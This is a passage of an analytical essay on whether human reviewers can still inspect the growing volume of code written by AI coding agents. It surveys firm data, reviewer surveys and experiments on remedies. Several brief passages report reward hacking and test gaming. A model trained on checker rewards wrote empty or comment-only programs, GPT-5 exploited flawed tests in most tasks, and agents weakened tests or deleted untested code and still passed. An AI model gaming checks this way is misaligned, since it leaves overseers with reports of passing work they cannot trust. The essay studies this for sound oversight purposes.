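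At Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour, inspecting all 10,788 lines would take 72 hours of meetings, and even the remaining tenth would take about seven. Developers in the second stage typically added fewer than 100 lines, so they could concentrate on the code near their changes. But a reviewer responsible for the whole addition can't skip the rest, and a fault may be in a part that the next developer never opens.

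The results also may not apply to coding agents. Most participants used assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and nobody handed the entire task to an agent. One participant who let a tool do most of the work still described steering it like a new colleague. People who guide a tool this closely are likely to notice some problems before anyone else sees the code.

The assistants cut the median time for the first stage, writing the code, by 30.7%, enough for a developer to produce about 1.4 times as much code in the same time. The experiment found no clear change in how long the next person takes, so reading could become the bottleneck even if the code is just as easy to understand.

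Few if any published experiments have asked reviewers to find known faults in agents' code under a time limit. Claims about whether people can still find the faults in such code therefore rest on indirect evidence, mostly from short pieces of code written by people.

### Systems too large for anyone to know

A system can also be too large for anyone to know even if every function in it is simple. The Lucent switch had about 5 million lines of code. At Fagan's limit of four hours of meetings a day, reading it once would take more than 8,300 working days, or over 30 years, and every release changed another half a million lines. Lucent kept developing the switch even though nobody could have known all of it in that much detail, and this was decades before coding agents existed.

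Large projects can work this way because each reviewer knows one part well and relies on colleagues who know the others. Fagan recommended that when a piece of code has many connections to other parts, the programmers of those parts should join the inspection meeting. If an agent wrote those parts and nobody has studied them since, there may be no one to invite who understands them.

This kind of difficulty needs different remedies than a tangled function does. A reader can usually work out a 240-line function in an afternoon, and an agent or a person can split it into smaller ones. But splitting doesn't reduce what a reviewer has to know about the rest of the system, and it may spread the logic across more places. For example, the alias missing from the agent's version of the scheduling library did no harm until later code relied on it, so a reviewer could have understood every line of that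 change and still not foreseen the failure.

The experiments on short pieces of code provide very little evidence about this problem, because their participants needed to know only one method and whatever it used. Metrics such as cyclomatic complexity don't measure it either, since they score each function separately. An agent could keep every function short and simple while the whole system grew beyond what its team knows.

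## Are human reviewers keeping up with coding agents?

Reviewers can fall behind even on simple code if there is enough of it. Companies that adopt coding agents produce much more code, and their reviews take longer. Company records don't measure how well reviewers understand the code they approve, so reviewers' own reports also matter.

### Slower reviews at 655 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering teams' work. The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026.

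They used difference-in-differences, as the Cursor study did, to compare firms that had adopted agents with firms that hadn't adopted them yet or never did. They argue that the two groups should be comparable because the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which probably had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. That is plausible, but if a firm also changed its review rules when it adopted agents, the method would count the effect of the new rules as an effect of the agents.

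Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarizes the November results:

| Outcome | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% |

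Completed tasks rose much less than code did, and the increase was only borderline significant. In the August version, which had 718 firms and data up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase above 12%. The new estimate is above 12%, so the effect may be growing, or the estimate may depend heavily on which firms and months are in the sample. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code while a person writes it, had much smaller effects. The estimated increase in pull requests was 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

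Firms responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Coding labor fell by an estimated 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. This shift has a limit because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new hire can't take over that work right away.

The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. The day before reading these results, Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to much more code by approving it without much scrutiny, and that what they ship breaks more often. He withdrew both claims but still has two reservations, which seem right: firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than average, and a count of bug reports isn't a count of outages.

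Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code and finished software. Quartz (2026) reports that agents raised the volume of code developers submitted for review by 180%, but that the gains shrank further along the way to a release. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, that elasticity gives

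output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, and human effort includes much more than review, such as deciding what to build.

### More changes, larger changes or both?

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with agents responsible for more than 80% of the increase. The lines of code in each change that a person merged rose 105.9% over the same year. If both increases applied to the same changes, each developer would have produced about three times as many lines as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of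 changes waiting for review.

These are year-over-year figures with no comparison group, so other changes at Meta could have contributed. The paper also uses them to justify an automated review system that Meta built. But the increases are large, and the company has little reason to exaggerate its backlog.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures for 2025 from Faros AI, another company that sells engineering analytics. The figures cover more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams and concern teams that used AI heavily.

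| Where | Number of changes | Size of each change | Review speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using Jellyfish | +35.7% | About +6% | Approval took 56.1% longer |
| Meta | +51% per developer | +105.9% | Fewer reviews within 24 hours |
| Teams tracked by Faros AI | +98% | +154% | Reviews took 91% longer |

The 6% is a rough figure, calculated by dividing the growth in lines by the growth in pull requests (1.44/1.357 = 1.06). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that the size of pull requests didn't change significantly in the August version, which fits this figure. Jellyfish had earlier found that AI-assisted pull requests contained 18% more code on average. A firm's overall average would rise by less than that if only some of its pull requests were AI-assisted.

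The size of changes also varies by tool. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests by Claude and Devin changed significantly more lines than human ones, while those by GitHub Copilot changed fewer. This may be partly because people give the tools different kinds of work. All three sets of company data show more changes, but the increase in the size of each change varies widely.

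### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where they did the work. Most interviewees had some of the heaviest review loads in two large codebases. The survey went out in July and August 2026 to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code, and about 9% responded.

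Respondents who found it difficult to keep up with reviews outnumbered those who didn't by 3.4 to 1. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up was harder and 22% said it was easier. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, while the median developer in Google's logs from a decade earlier spent 2.6 hours. The companies and methods differ too much to attribute the whole gap to agents, but it is in the direction one would expect if agents added to review work.

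Newman and colleagues also asked which problems had become more or less common:

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| I spent extra time on a poorly explained change | 42% | 25% |
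| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The code broke style or design conventions | 33% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The size of changes stands out and was also the most frequent problem, with 47% of respondents saying that at least half the changes they reviewed were too large. Descriptions of changes improved, perhaps because models write them, but authors became less able to explain their own changes. These comparisons rely on people's memories of how things used to be, and each includes only about 240 to 320 people.

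The interviews help explain why authors are a problem. Some reviewers asked why the code did something and learned that the agent had written it that way and the author had left it alone. Others left comments that the author just passed on to an agent. Reviewers also used to read less closely when an experienced colleague had written the code. Now they often can't tell how much of the code that colleague wrote or even read, so one interviewee reviews every change as closely as an intern's. A reviewer may therefore need more time for a change even if the code is no more complex than before.

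Some colleagues don't want that scrutiny. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

The survey contradicted some of what interviewees said. Interviewees described more repeated mistakes and more authors who ignored their comments, while survey respondents said both had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who do the most reviewing may have a worse experience than typical reviewers. If so, the survey understates the strain on them.

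People who had used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who hadn't (r = 0.16). The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews faster (68%, compared with 11% who said slower) and better (78%, compared with 4% who said worse). AI may well save time on each change, but not enough to offset the growth in the number and size of changes. But 46% said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient.

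### Is each change harder to inspect?

The delays could arise because each change is harder to inspect, or because there are more changes and longer ones. Slow reviews alone aren't enough to tell which. Suppose a team can review 20 pull requests a day and receives 18. If agents raise the number received to 24, the backlog grows by four a day and everyone waits longer, even though no change is harder to read. A backlog like this could account for the entire 59.9% increase in the wait for a reviewer to start.

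The increase in active review time looks more like evidence of difficulty, since that time is counted only after a reviewer has started. But it may include the time the code's author spends on revisions. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes rose in the August version from 13% to about 25%. If a pull request takes one day when it needs no changes and five when it does, this rise alone would increase the average from 1.52 days to 2, almost a third, even if reviewers read as quickly as before.

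The labor estimates also suggest that review work grew because there was more code. Review labor rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so the effort per line hardly changed. This calculation is rough because the labor figure is an estimate and reviewers don't read every line that engineers write. Effort per line could also stay the same if the code got harder to understand but reviewers didn't slow down. Still, if agents' code usually took much longer to understand and reviewers were taking that time, effort per line should have risen.

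More requested changes and more comments suggest that code now arrives less finished. Pipeline Mag concludes that the bottleneck is the quality of the drafts rather than their number, because pull requests didn't get bigger. That conclusion goes too far, since there were 23% more pull requests in the August version and each one needs a reviewer.

Review standards may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company had started requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. A rule like that could lengthen reviews and increase requests for changes even if the code was as good as before.

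Code that needs more repair isn't necessarily hard to inspect, because a reviewer who asks for a correction has seen the problem. We don't know how many faults reviewers miss, and can't tell from their comments. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 40 faults and reviewers catch half. Later, 136 pull requests contain 76 faults, and reviewers still catch half. Comments about faults rise by 40% per pull request, close to the increase at the Jellyfish firms, while missed faults rise from 20 to 38.

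The flat number of bug reports is evidence against such a sharp rise at these firms. It isn't conclusive, because some faults take months to appear and users never report others.

The data suggest that the strain on reviewers comes mainly from the volume of code. They receive more changes everywhere researchers have looked, and in some companies each change is also much larger. Reasonable evidence suggests that changes need more correction and that authors understand them less, which adds work to each review. There is little evidence from workplaces that the code has become more complex line for line. That fits the Cursor study, in which most of the rise in complexity came from more code. But none of these company studies measured how long people took to understand agent and human changes of the same size, so a moderate difference in difficulty could easily have gone unnoticed.

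### How much code goes unread?

The open-source projects studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) merged an average of 34.5% of their agent pull requests without human review, only slightly more than the 30.5% for human pull requests. The share of agent pull requests that people review has been rising steadily.

However, agents' code gets less review. No review comments were left on 50.2% of agent pull requests, compared with 37.9% of human ones, and a second person was less likely to take part. These records can omit people who read the code while guiding the agent, and can include reviews that involved little more than a click.

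In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that reviewers were struggling.

But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In answer to another question, 58% said they understood what a change was for but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. The gap between 82% and 26% is the most worrying result here, because a company could truthfully report that people review nearly all its code even if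 many of those reviewers don't fully understand it. However, confidence is a poor measure of understanding, as the experiments with Java methods showed, and reviewers may never have understood every detail of human-written code either.

Some companies have deliberately stopped requiring a person to read every change. Meta's automated system had merged more than 331,000 changes when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Its rules let some agent-written changes go in without human review if they pass a series of checks, while riskier changes still go to people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Newman and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The review load rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

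Little is publicly known about what happens inside the leading AI laboratories. None of them seems to publish what share of its AI-written code people read before it is used.

According to Newman and colleagues, OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." OpenAI's example shows that a leading laboratory has tried working this way, but not how much of the code behind its models or products is made like that.

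Reviewers will probably face more pressure to read less of the code. Chen and Stratton simulated the next five years and, according to Woodruff, found that software output would rise 57.8% by 2031 if review stayed at its current pace, but 341.4% if it sped up as much as coding. Such a long projection depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but a gap close to that size would give managers a strong reason to speed up reviews. They could do it by making changes easier to understand or by letting more code through unread. Time to approval falls in both cases, so a manager who tracks only that number can't tell which one happened.

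## What can keep agent-written code open to human inspection?

Teams can try to make agents' code easier to inspect by keeping changes small, training models to write simpler code, blocking code that fails automatic checks, or tidying the code afterwards. Most of these remedies have a counterpart in genetic programming, often with similar side effects. People can also check something such as the specification or the tests instead of reading every line, but then they can miss some faults.

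### Smaller changes

A team can cap the size of pull requests. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) found that projects merged Copilot's pull requests more often when they were short and well scoped, and when someone had split the task into concrete steps. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents and found that Claude Code's pull requests took longer to get a first review and had more code smells, but their median size was also about eight times that of the others. Easy tasks tend to produce small changes, so neither result shows that splitting a given change would help.

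Splitting a large change can also cause trouble. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a feature at Google that was too large for any single reviewer to grasp. When the team divided it, the first pull request couldn't merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole.

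In genetic programming, a hard limit on program size stops growth altogether. A cap on pull request size limits only how much each change can add, so 100 pull requests of 200 lines can still add 20,000 lines. Such a cap is closer to size-fair crossover, which restricts how much larger a new branch can be than the one it replaces.

Agents can also keep changes small by leaving working code alone. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Half the repairs required changing only one token. In one case a one-line correction was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including several input checks and conversions. Both versions passed the same five tests.

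The main measure was the share of a function's tokens that a model changed beyond the minimal fix. Changing 21 tokens out of 100 when one would do gives an excess of 0.20. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 when the prompt also asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible. With that request, the fixes added 26.6% less cognitive complexity, and the share that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

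This measure matched people's judgments unusually well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes, and they considered the fix with the smaller excess easier to review in 94.8% of the cases they decided. However, they weren't looking for hidden faults, and the functions averaged only about ten lines.

Over many changes, telling an agent to preserve existing code could make the code as a whole harder to follow, even if each change is easy to review. The 240-line function in *SlopCodeBench* grew because the agent kept adding to code it already had. An agent told to preserve existing code has even less reason to reorganize it.

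### Comparing techniques on equal terms

Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* reviews 628 studies and reports a large experiment. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than their target, so a method that tidied code might have made it slower or less secure without anyone noticing. Kadam ran up to ten techniques on each of four models and measured correctness, maintainability, speed and security every time.

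Many techniques call a model several times, and extra attempts alone often improve the results. Kadam therefore compared each technique with a simple baseline that used the same number of calls. In the baseline, the model writes four programs, and a script discards those that fail the examples in the task. Of the rest, the script keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analysis, which checks code automatically without running it. This resembles lexicographic parsimony pressure, but it minimizes warnings instead of size.

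These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5. The single answer takes one call and the other techniques take up to four.

| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Readability (1–5) | Old exercises solved | New contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 | 96.4% | 69.8% |
| Quality instruction | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 | 99.1% | 68.7% |
| Self-critique | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 | 89.5% | 67.9% |
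| AI reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 | 95.8% | 65.9% |
| Best of four | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Checker feedback | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 | 90.2% | 72.2% |

A language model gave the readability scores. The old exercises are from HumanEval+, which models have probably seen in training, while the contest problems are newer than all four models.

On every model, the best of four programs had fewer issues than programs produced with a quality instruction, self-critique or an AI reviewer. Much of those techniques' apparent benefit therefore comes from having more attempts. With a single call, the quality instruction raised the number of issues by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines.

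In *SlopCodeBench*, by contrast, instructions greatly reduced structural erosion. Its prompt listed particular faults, such as "god functions" and variables used only once, while Kadam's instruction only named the quality to aim for. Specific instructions may work where general ones don't, though the studies also used different tasks and measures.

With checker feedback, the model receives up to three warnings at a time and revises its code. On all four models, the revised code had 61% to 64% fewer issues than a single answer and about half as many as best of four. But its readability score was lower than for best of four on every model, and cognitive complexity didn't consistently improve. Two people who rated a sample of the programs, without knowing which technique had produced them, didn't find the code noticeably clearer. No technique differed from best of four by more than 0.19 points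 on a five-point scale, which is within the margin of error.

Checker feedback also made some programs less correct. On the old exercises, Opus 5.5 scored 6.2 points lower than with a single answer, and one of Google's Gemma 4 models scored 9.9 points lower, even though each revision had to pass the examples in the task. Scores on the new contest problems showed no clear loss, but that test could have missed a drop of less than about six points. On larger tasks in existing codebases, Opus 5.5 solved 66.2% with checker feedback and 75.2% without it, while the other three models showed no clear change.

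Using a stronger model may help as much as any of these techniques. Across 13 models, those that solved more contest problems also wrote code with far fewer issues per 1,000 lines (r = −0.96).

Most of the maintainability results come from short programs rather than large codebases. The scores also include programs that failed their tests, and these programs can look tidy because they do less. The two raters were Kadam and a colleague, so replication by outsiders would be valuable.

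### Rewarding simpler code in training

Rewarding a model for short or maintainable code during training is a form of parsimony pressure, so it too can lead to trivial programs. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes early experiments in which the reward depended only on what automatic checkers found. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments. Adding a reward for code that worked fixed this.

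Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward for passing tests without triggering warnings. The trained models produced about a third fewer issues per 1,000 lines than the untrained models did when the best of four answers was kept. Cognitive complexity didn't change significantly, and the readability score improved for only one of the two models. On the old exercises, one model scored 7.7 points lower than a single answer from its untrained version, and the other scored 3.7 points higher. Neither model's score changed significantly on the new contest problems.

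Training models to make small edits looks more promising. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that a model trained by reinforcement learning fixed 78.2% of bugs of kinds it hadn't seen in training, with an average excess of only 0.05 and no loss of general coding ability. The reward probably works better here because a bug fix has a minimum size. An empty edit fails the tests.

Developers of commercial agents also shape how code is written. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training of Cursor's coding model includes rewards for coding style. It also includes a length penalty, but on the agent's work, measured by a weighted total x of its thinking, tool use and messages:

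penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the penalty curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, totals of 3, 8 and 15 give penalties of 2, 4 and 6, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. This encourages the agent to finish easy tasks quickly while leaving it room to think about hard ones. The penalty could shorten code, because agents typically write files through tool calls, but it could also discourage them from taking extra steps to clean up the code.

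### Gates that agents can satisfy without clearer code

Many teams use static analysis as a gate that blocks a change until it passes. A gate that rejects any function with a cyclomatic complexity above 10 resembles a hard limit on program size, in that an agent can satisfy it by moving code around. Suppose an agent takes a function with 36 decision points, and therefore a complexity of 37, and splits it into four functions with nine decision points each. Each new function has a complexity of 10, so structural erosion falls from 1 to 0, although the code still contains all 36 decision points. The split makes the code easier to read if each function has a clear purpose, but if the agent cut at arbitrary places, a reader has to jump between four functions to follow one process.

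Kadam collects several cases in which automated tools missed problems in code. In one study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed CodeQL, an automatic checker. In another, nearly empty output got a perfect Maintainability Index score. In a third, adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden deterioration from 12.5% to 20.8%, because its rules didn't detect when a model removed defensive code.

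Despite these failures, a gate can reliably block a specific fault it can detect, such as a forbidden dependency between two parts of a system. Passing the gate is much weaker evidence that the code is clear.

### Cleaning up afterwards

A separate simplification pass resembles removing ineffective code from evolved programs, except that an agent may also restructure code that affects what the program does. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent tidy 24,620 contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. It tidied each solution twice, once using only its own judgment and once with access to CodeScene's code-smell reports and CodeHealth score. The agent never saw the tests, which the researchers ran afterwards.

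Without the reports, the agent mostly made superficial changes such as renaming variables, which made up 41% of its changes in Java and 57% in Python. With the reports, it split up functions much more often, and the share of cleanups that raised the CodeHealth score and passed the tests rose from 18–34%, depending on the language, to 43–60%.

However, 21% to 40% of the cleanups done with reports failed the tests or didn't run, compared with 18% to 38% of those done without them. The agent also moved some of the complexity to the connections between functions. In Java, overlong functions nearly disappeared, but cases of functions with too many inputs rose from 1,080 to 4,825. For the least healthy code, with a CodeHealth score below about 5 in C++ and 7 in Python, the reports made a successful cleanup less likely.

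The experiment used a fairly small model, and a stronger one that could run the tests would presumably break less. The experiment used CodeHealth both as a guide and to measure success, and Borg works for the company that sells it.

Agents also have difficulty choosing what to restructure. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did well when given detailed instructions for a restructuring, but when given only an area to improve, they often failed to find the change that the project's developers had chosen. Asking them to propose a plan before starting helped. A team may therefore get more from an agent's cleanup if someone who knows the codebase reviews the plan before the agent begins.

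### Shortening proofs with an exact checker

A cleanup pass is much safer when a program can confirm that nothing essential has changed. This is possible for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Models trained to write Lean proofs are typically rewarded only for correctness, and their proofs can be extremely long. One model's proof of a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the ordinary written proof.

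*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to shorten such proofs. First, an automatic tool deletes steps that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the starting point for the next round. In one version of the training, cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 600 earns a reward of 0.4, but an invalid proof earns nothing, so the model gains nothing by writing an empty one.

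Repeated shortening cut the average proof from 334 tokens to 75 on one set of problems and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder set. Longer proofs were harder to shorten. Deleting useless steps alone shortened the proofs by only 10% and 7%, so most of the excess was roundabout reasoning rather than useless steps. Repairing failed attempts didn't help much, because the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

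A shorter proof isn't always clearer, because one powerful command can replace several steps that would have helped a reader see why the result is true. Gu and colleagues measured the proofs' length and checking time, but not how well people understood them.

Ordinary code has no equally strong safeguard. Lean confirms that the shorter proof establishes the same theorem, but tests check the shorter program only in the cases they cover, so an agent can delete the code for an untested case and still pass every test.

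### A million lines written by agents

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line, including the tests. A team that grew from three to seven engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and the codebase reached roughly a million lines. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to.

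The engineers could hardly have read everything. The codebase grew by about 670 lines per pull request, and with 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for about 2,300 new lines daily. Inspecting those lines once would take more than 15 hours at IBM's 1976 rate for operating-system code, and more than four hours at Aetna's much faster rate.

The codebase accumulated clutter because Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up. They then wrote rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now look for violations and open small cleanup pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Automated checks also limit file sizes and which parts of the system can depend on which others, and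 their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

Lopopolo's account is useful for understanding how a team can work with so much code, but it isn't good evidence that people can inspect the result. Lopopolo gives no fault rates or comparison with another project, and OpenAI sells Codex. The code only has to be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs", so it may not suit human readers. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

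### Reading specifications, tests and proofs instead

People can review a specification, which states what the code should do, and leave the code itself to agents and automatic checks. A specification is usually shorter than the program, but someone still has to check that it asks for the right thing. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, so the specification also has to say that the output contains the same items as the input. Problems that the specification doesn't cover, such as slowness or unwanted extra behavior, can go unnoticed.

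If people review the tests, they need to check which cases the tests cover and whether the agent has weakened or bypassed them. One project described by Kadam gave an old set of coding exercises 80 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by up to 19–29%. On a benchmark designed to catch models that exploit flawed tests, GPT-5 did so in 76% of tasks. An agent that writes both the code and the tests can also make the same mistake in both.

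Passing ordinary tests is especially poor evidence that code is secure. In Kadam's experiment, which used a benchmark with both functional and security tests, the share of tasks each frontier model passed was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. If a trusted checker accepts the proof, nobody needs to read it, and people can skip much of the code. They still have to check the specification and the proof's assumptions, such as how the operating system behaves, and make sure that the program in use is the one the proof covers. Proofs suit sorting routines and cryptographic functions better than screen layouts, because it is hard to define precisely what makes a layout good.

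### AI reviewers

AI reviewers can look for faults before a person sees the code, but Kadam's results don't support relying on them alone. When a second copy of the model reviewed each program, security was no better than with best-of-four sampling in any of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in seven. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have missed the same faults twice, and a different model as reviewer might do better.

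AI judgments of readability are also unreliable. Kadam cites a study in which models changed their scores when someone renamed variables or added comments. In another study, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and only 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own AI judge agreed with people much more closely, so reliability depends heavily on the model and the instructions.

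AI can also help people decide what to read. For every pull request, Boonstra's team adds an AI-written guide that describes the change, what it might break and how risky it is. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) describes using coding agents to sort through incoming pull requests on open-source projects.

Developers seem to want more help of this kind. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that every line of a model's code looks equally confident, so reviewers can't tell where the model was uncertain. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), the research paper behind that article, describes a tool that 17 practitioners helped design. The tool divides a large change into chunks and marks the risk of individual lines and files. In a survey of 43 software professionals, 63% expected it to reduce review effort. That is encouraging, but they were judging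 a prototype, and their expectation of less effort doesn't show that the tool would help reviewers find more faults.

With all these tools, a fault can survive in code that the AI labels low risk or describes incorrectly, so someone has to compare the descriptions with the code at least occasionally. Reviewers may stop doing that under pressure. Boonstra reports that developers facing a constant stream of small approvals began to click "Approve" by reflex.

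### Do people need to read most of the code?

Some engineers argue that people don't always need to read agent-written code. Programmers already use libraries they have never read and run machine code that almost nobody reads, relying on tests and experience. Osmani argues that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A single developer with a prototype and no users can rely heavily on tests, but a team that handles customers' payments can't. Lopopolo adds that when agents produce code much faster than people can read it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

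This argument is convincing for code that does little harm when it fails. But a fault is easy to correct only if someone notices it and can undo the damage, and nobody can recall a leaked password. The comparison with libraries is also weaker than it looks, because an agent's new code hasn't had the years of use by many people that a popular library usually has.

Some evidence, though far from conclusive, suggests that merging code unread is risky. Osmani cites Faros AI figures for 22,000 developers, which show that merges without any review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI use. Faros sells to companies worried about such problems, and the figures don't show that the unreviewed changes caused the incidents. At firms that use Jellyfish, by contrast, bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

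A team that lets low-risk code through unread can check how often that code has serious faults by having someone read a random sample of the changes in full. If a sample of 100 contains no serious faults, the share of unread changes that have them is probably below about 3%, provided the readers would have recognized such faults. If serious faults turn up, the team is letting too much through unread.
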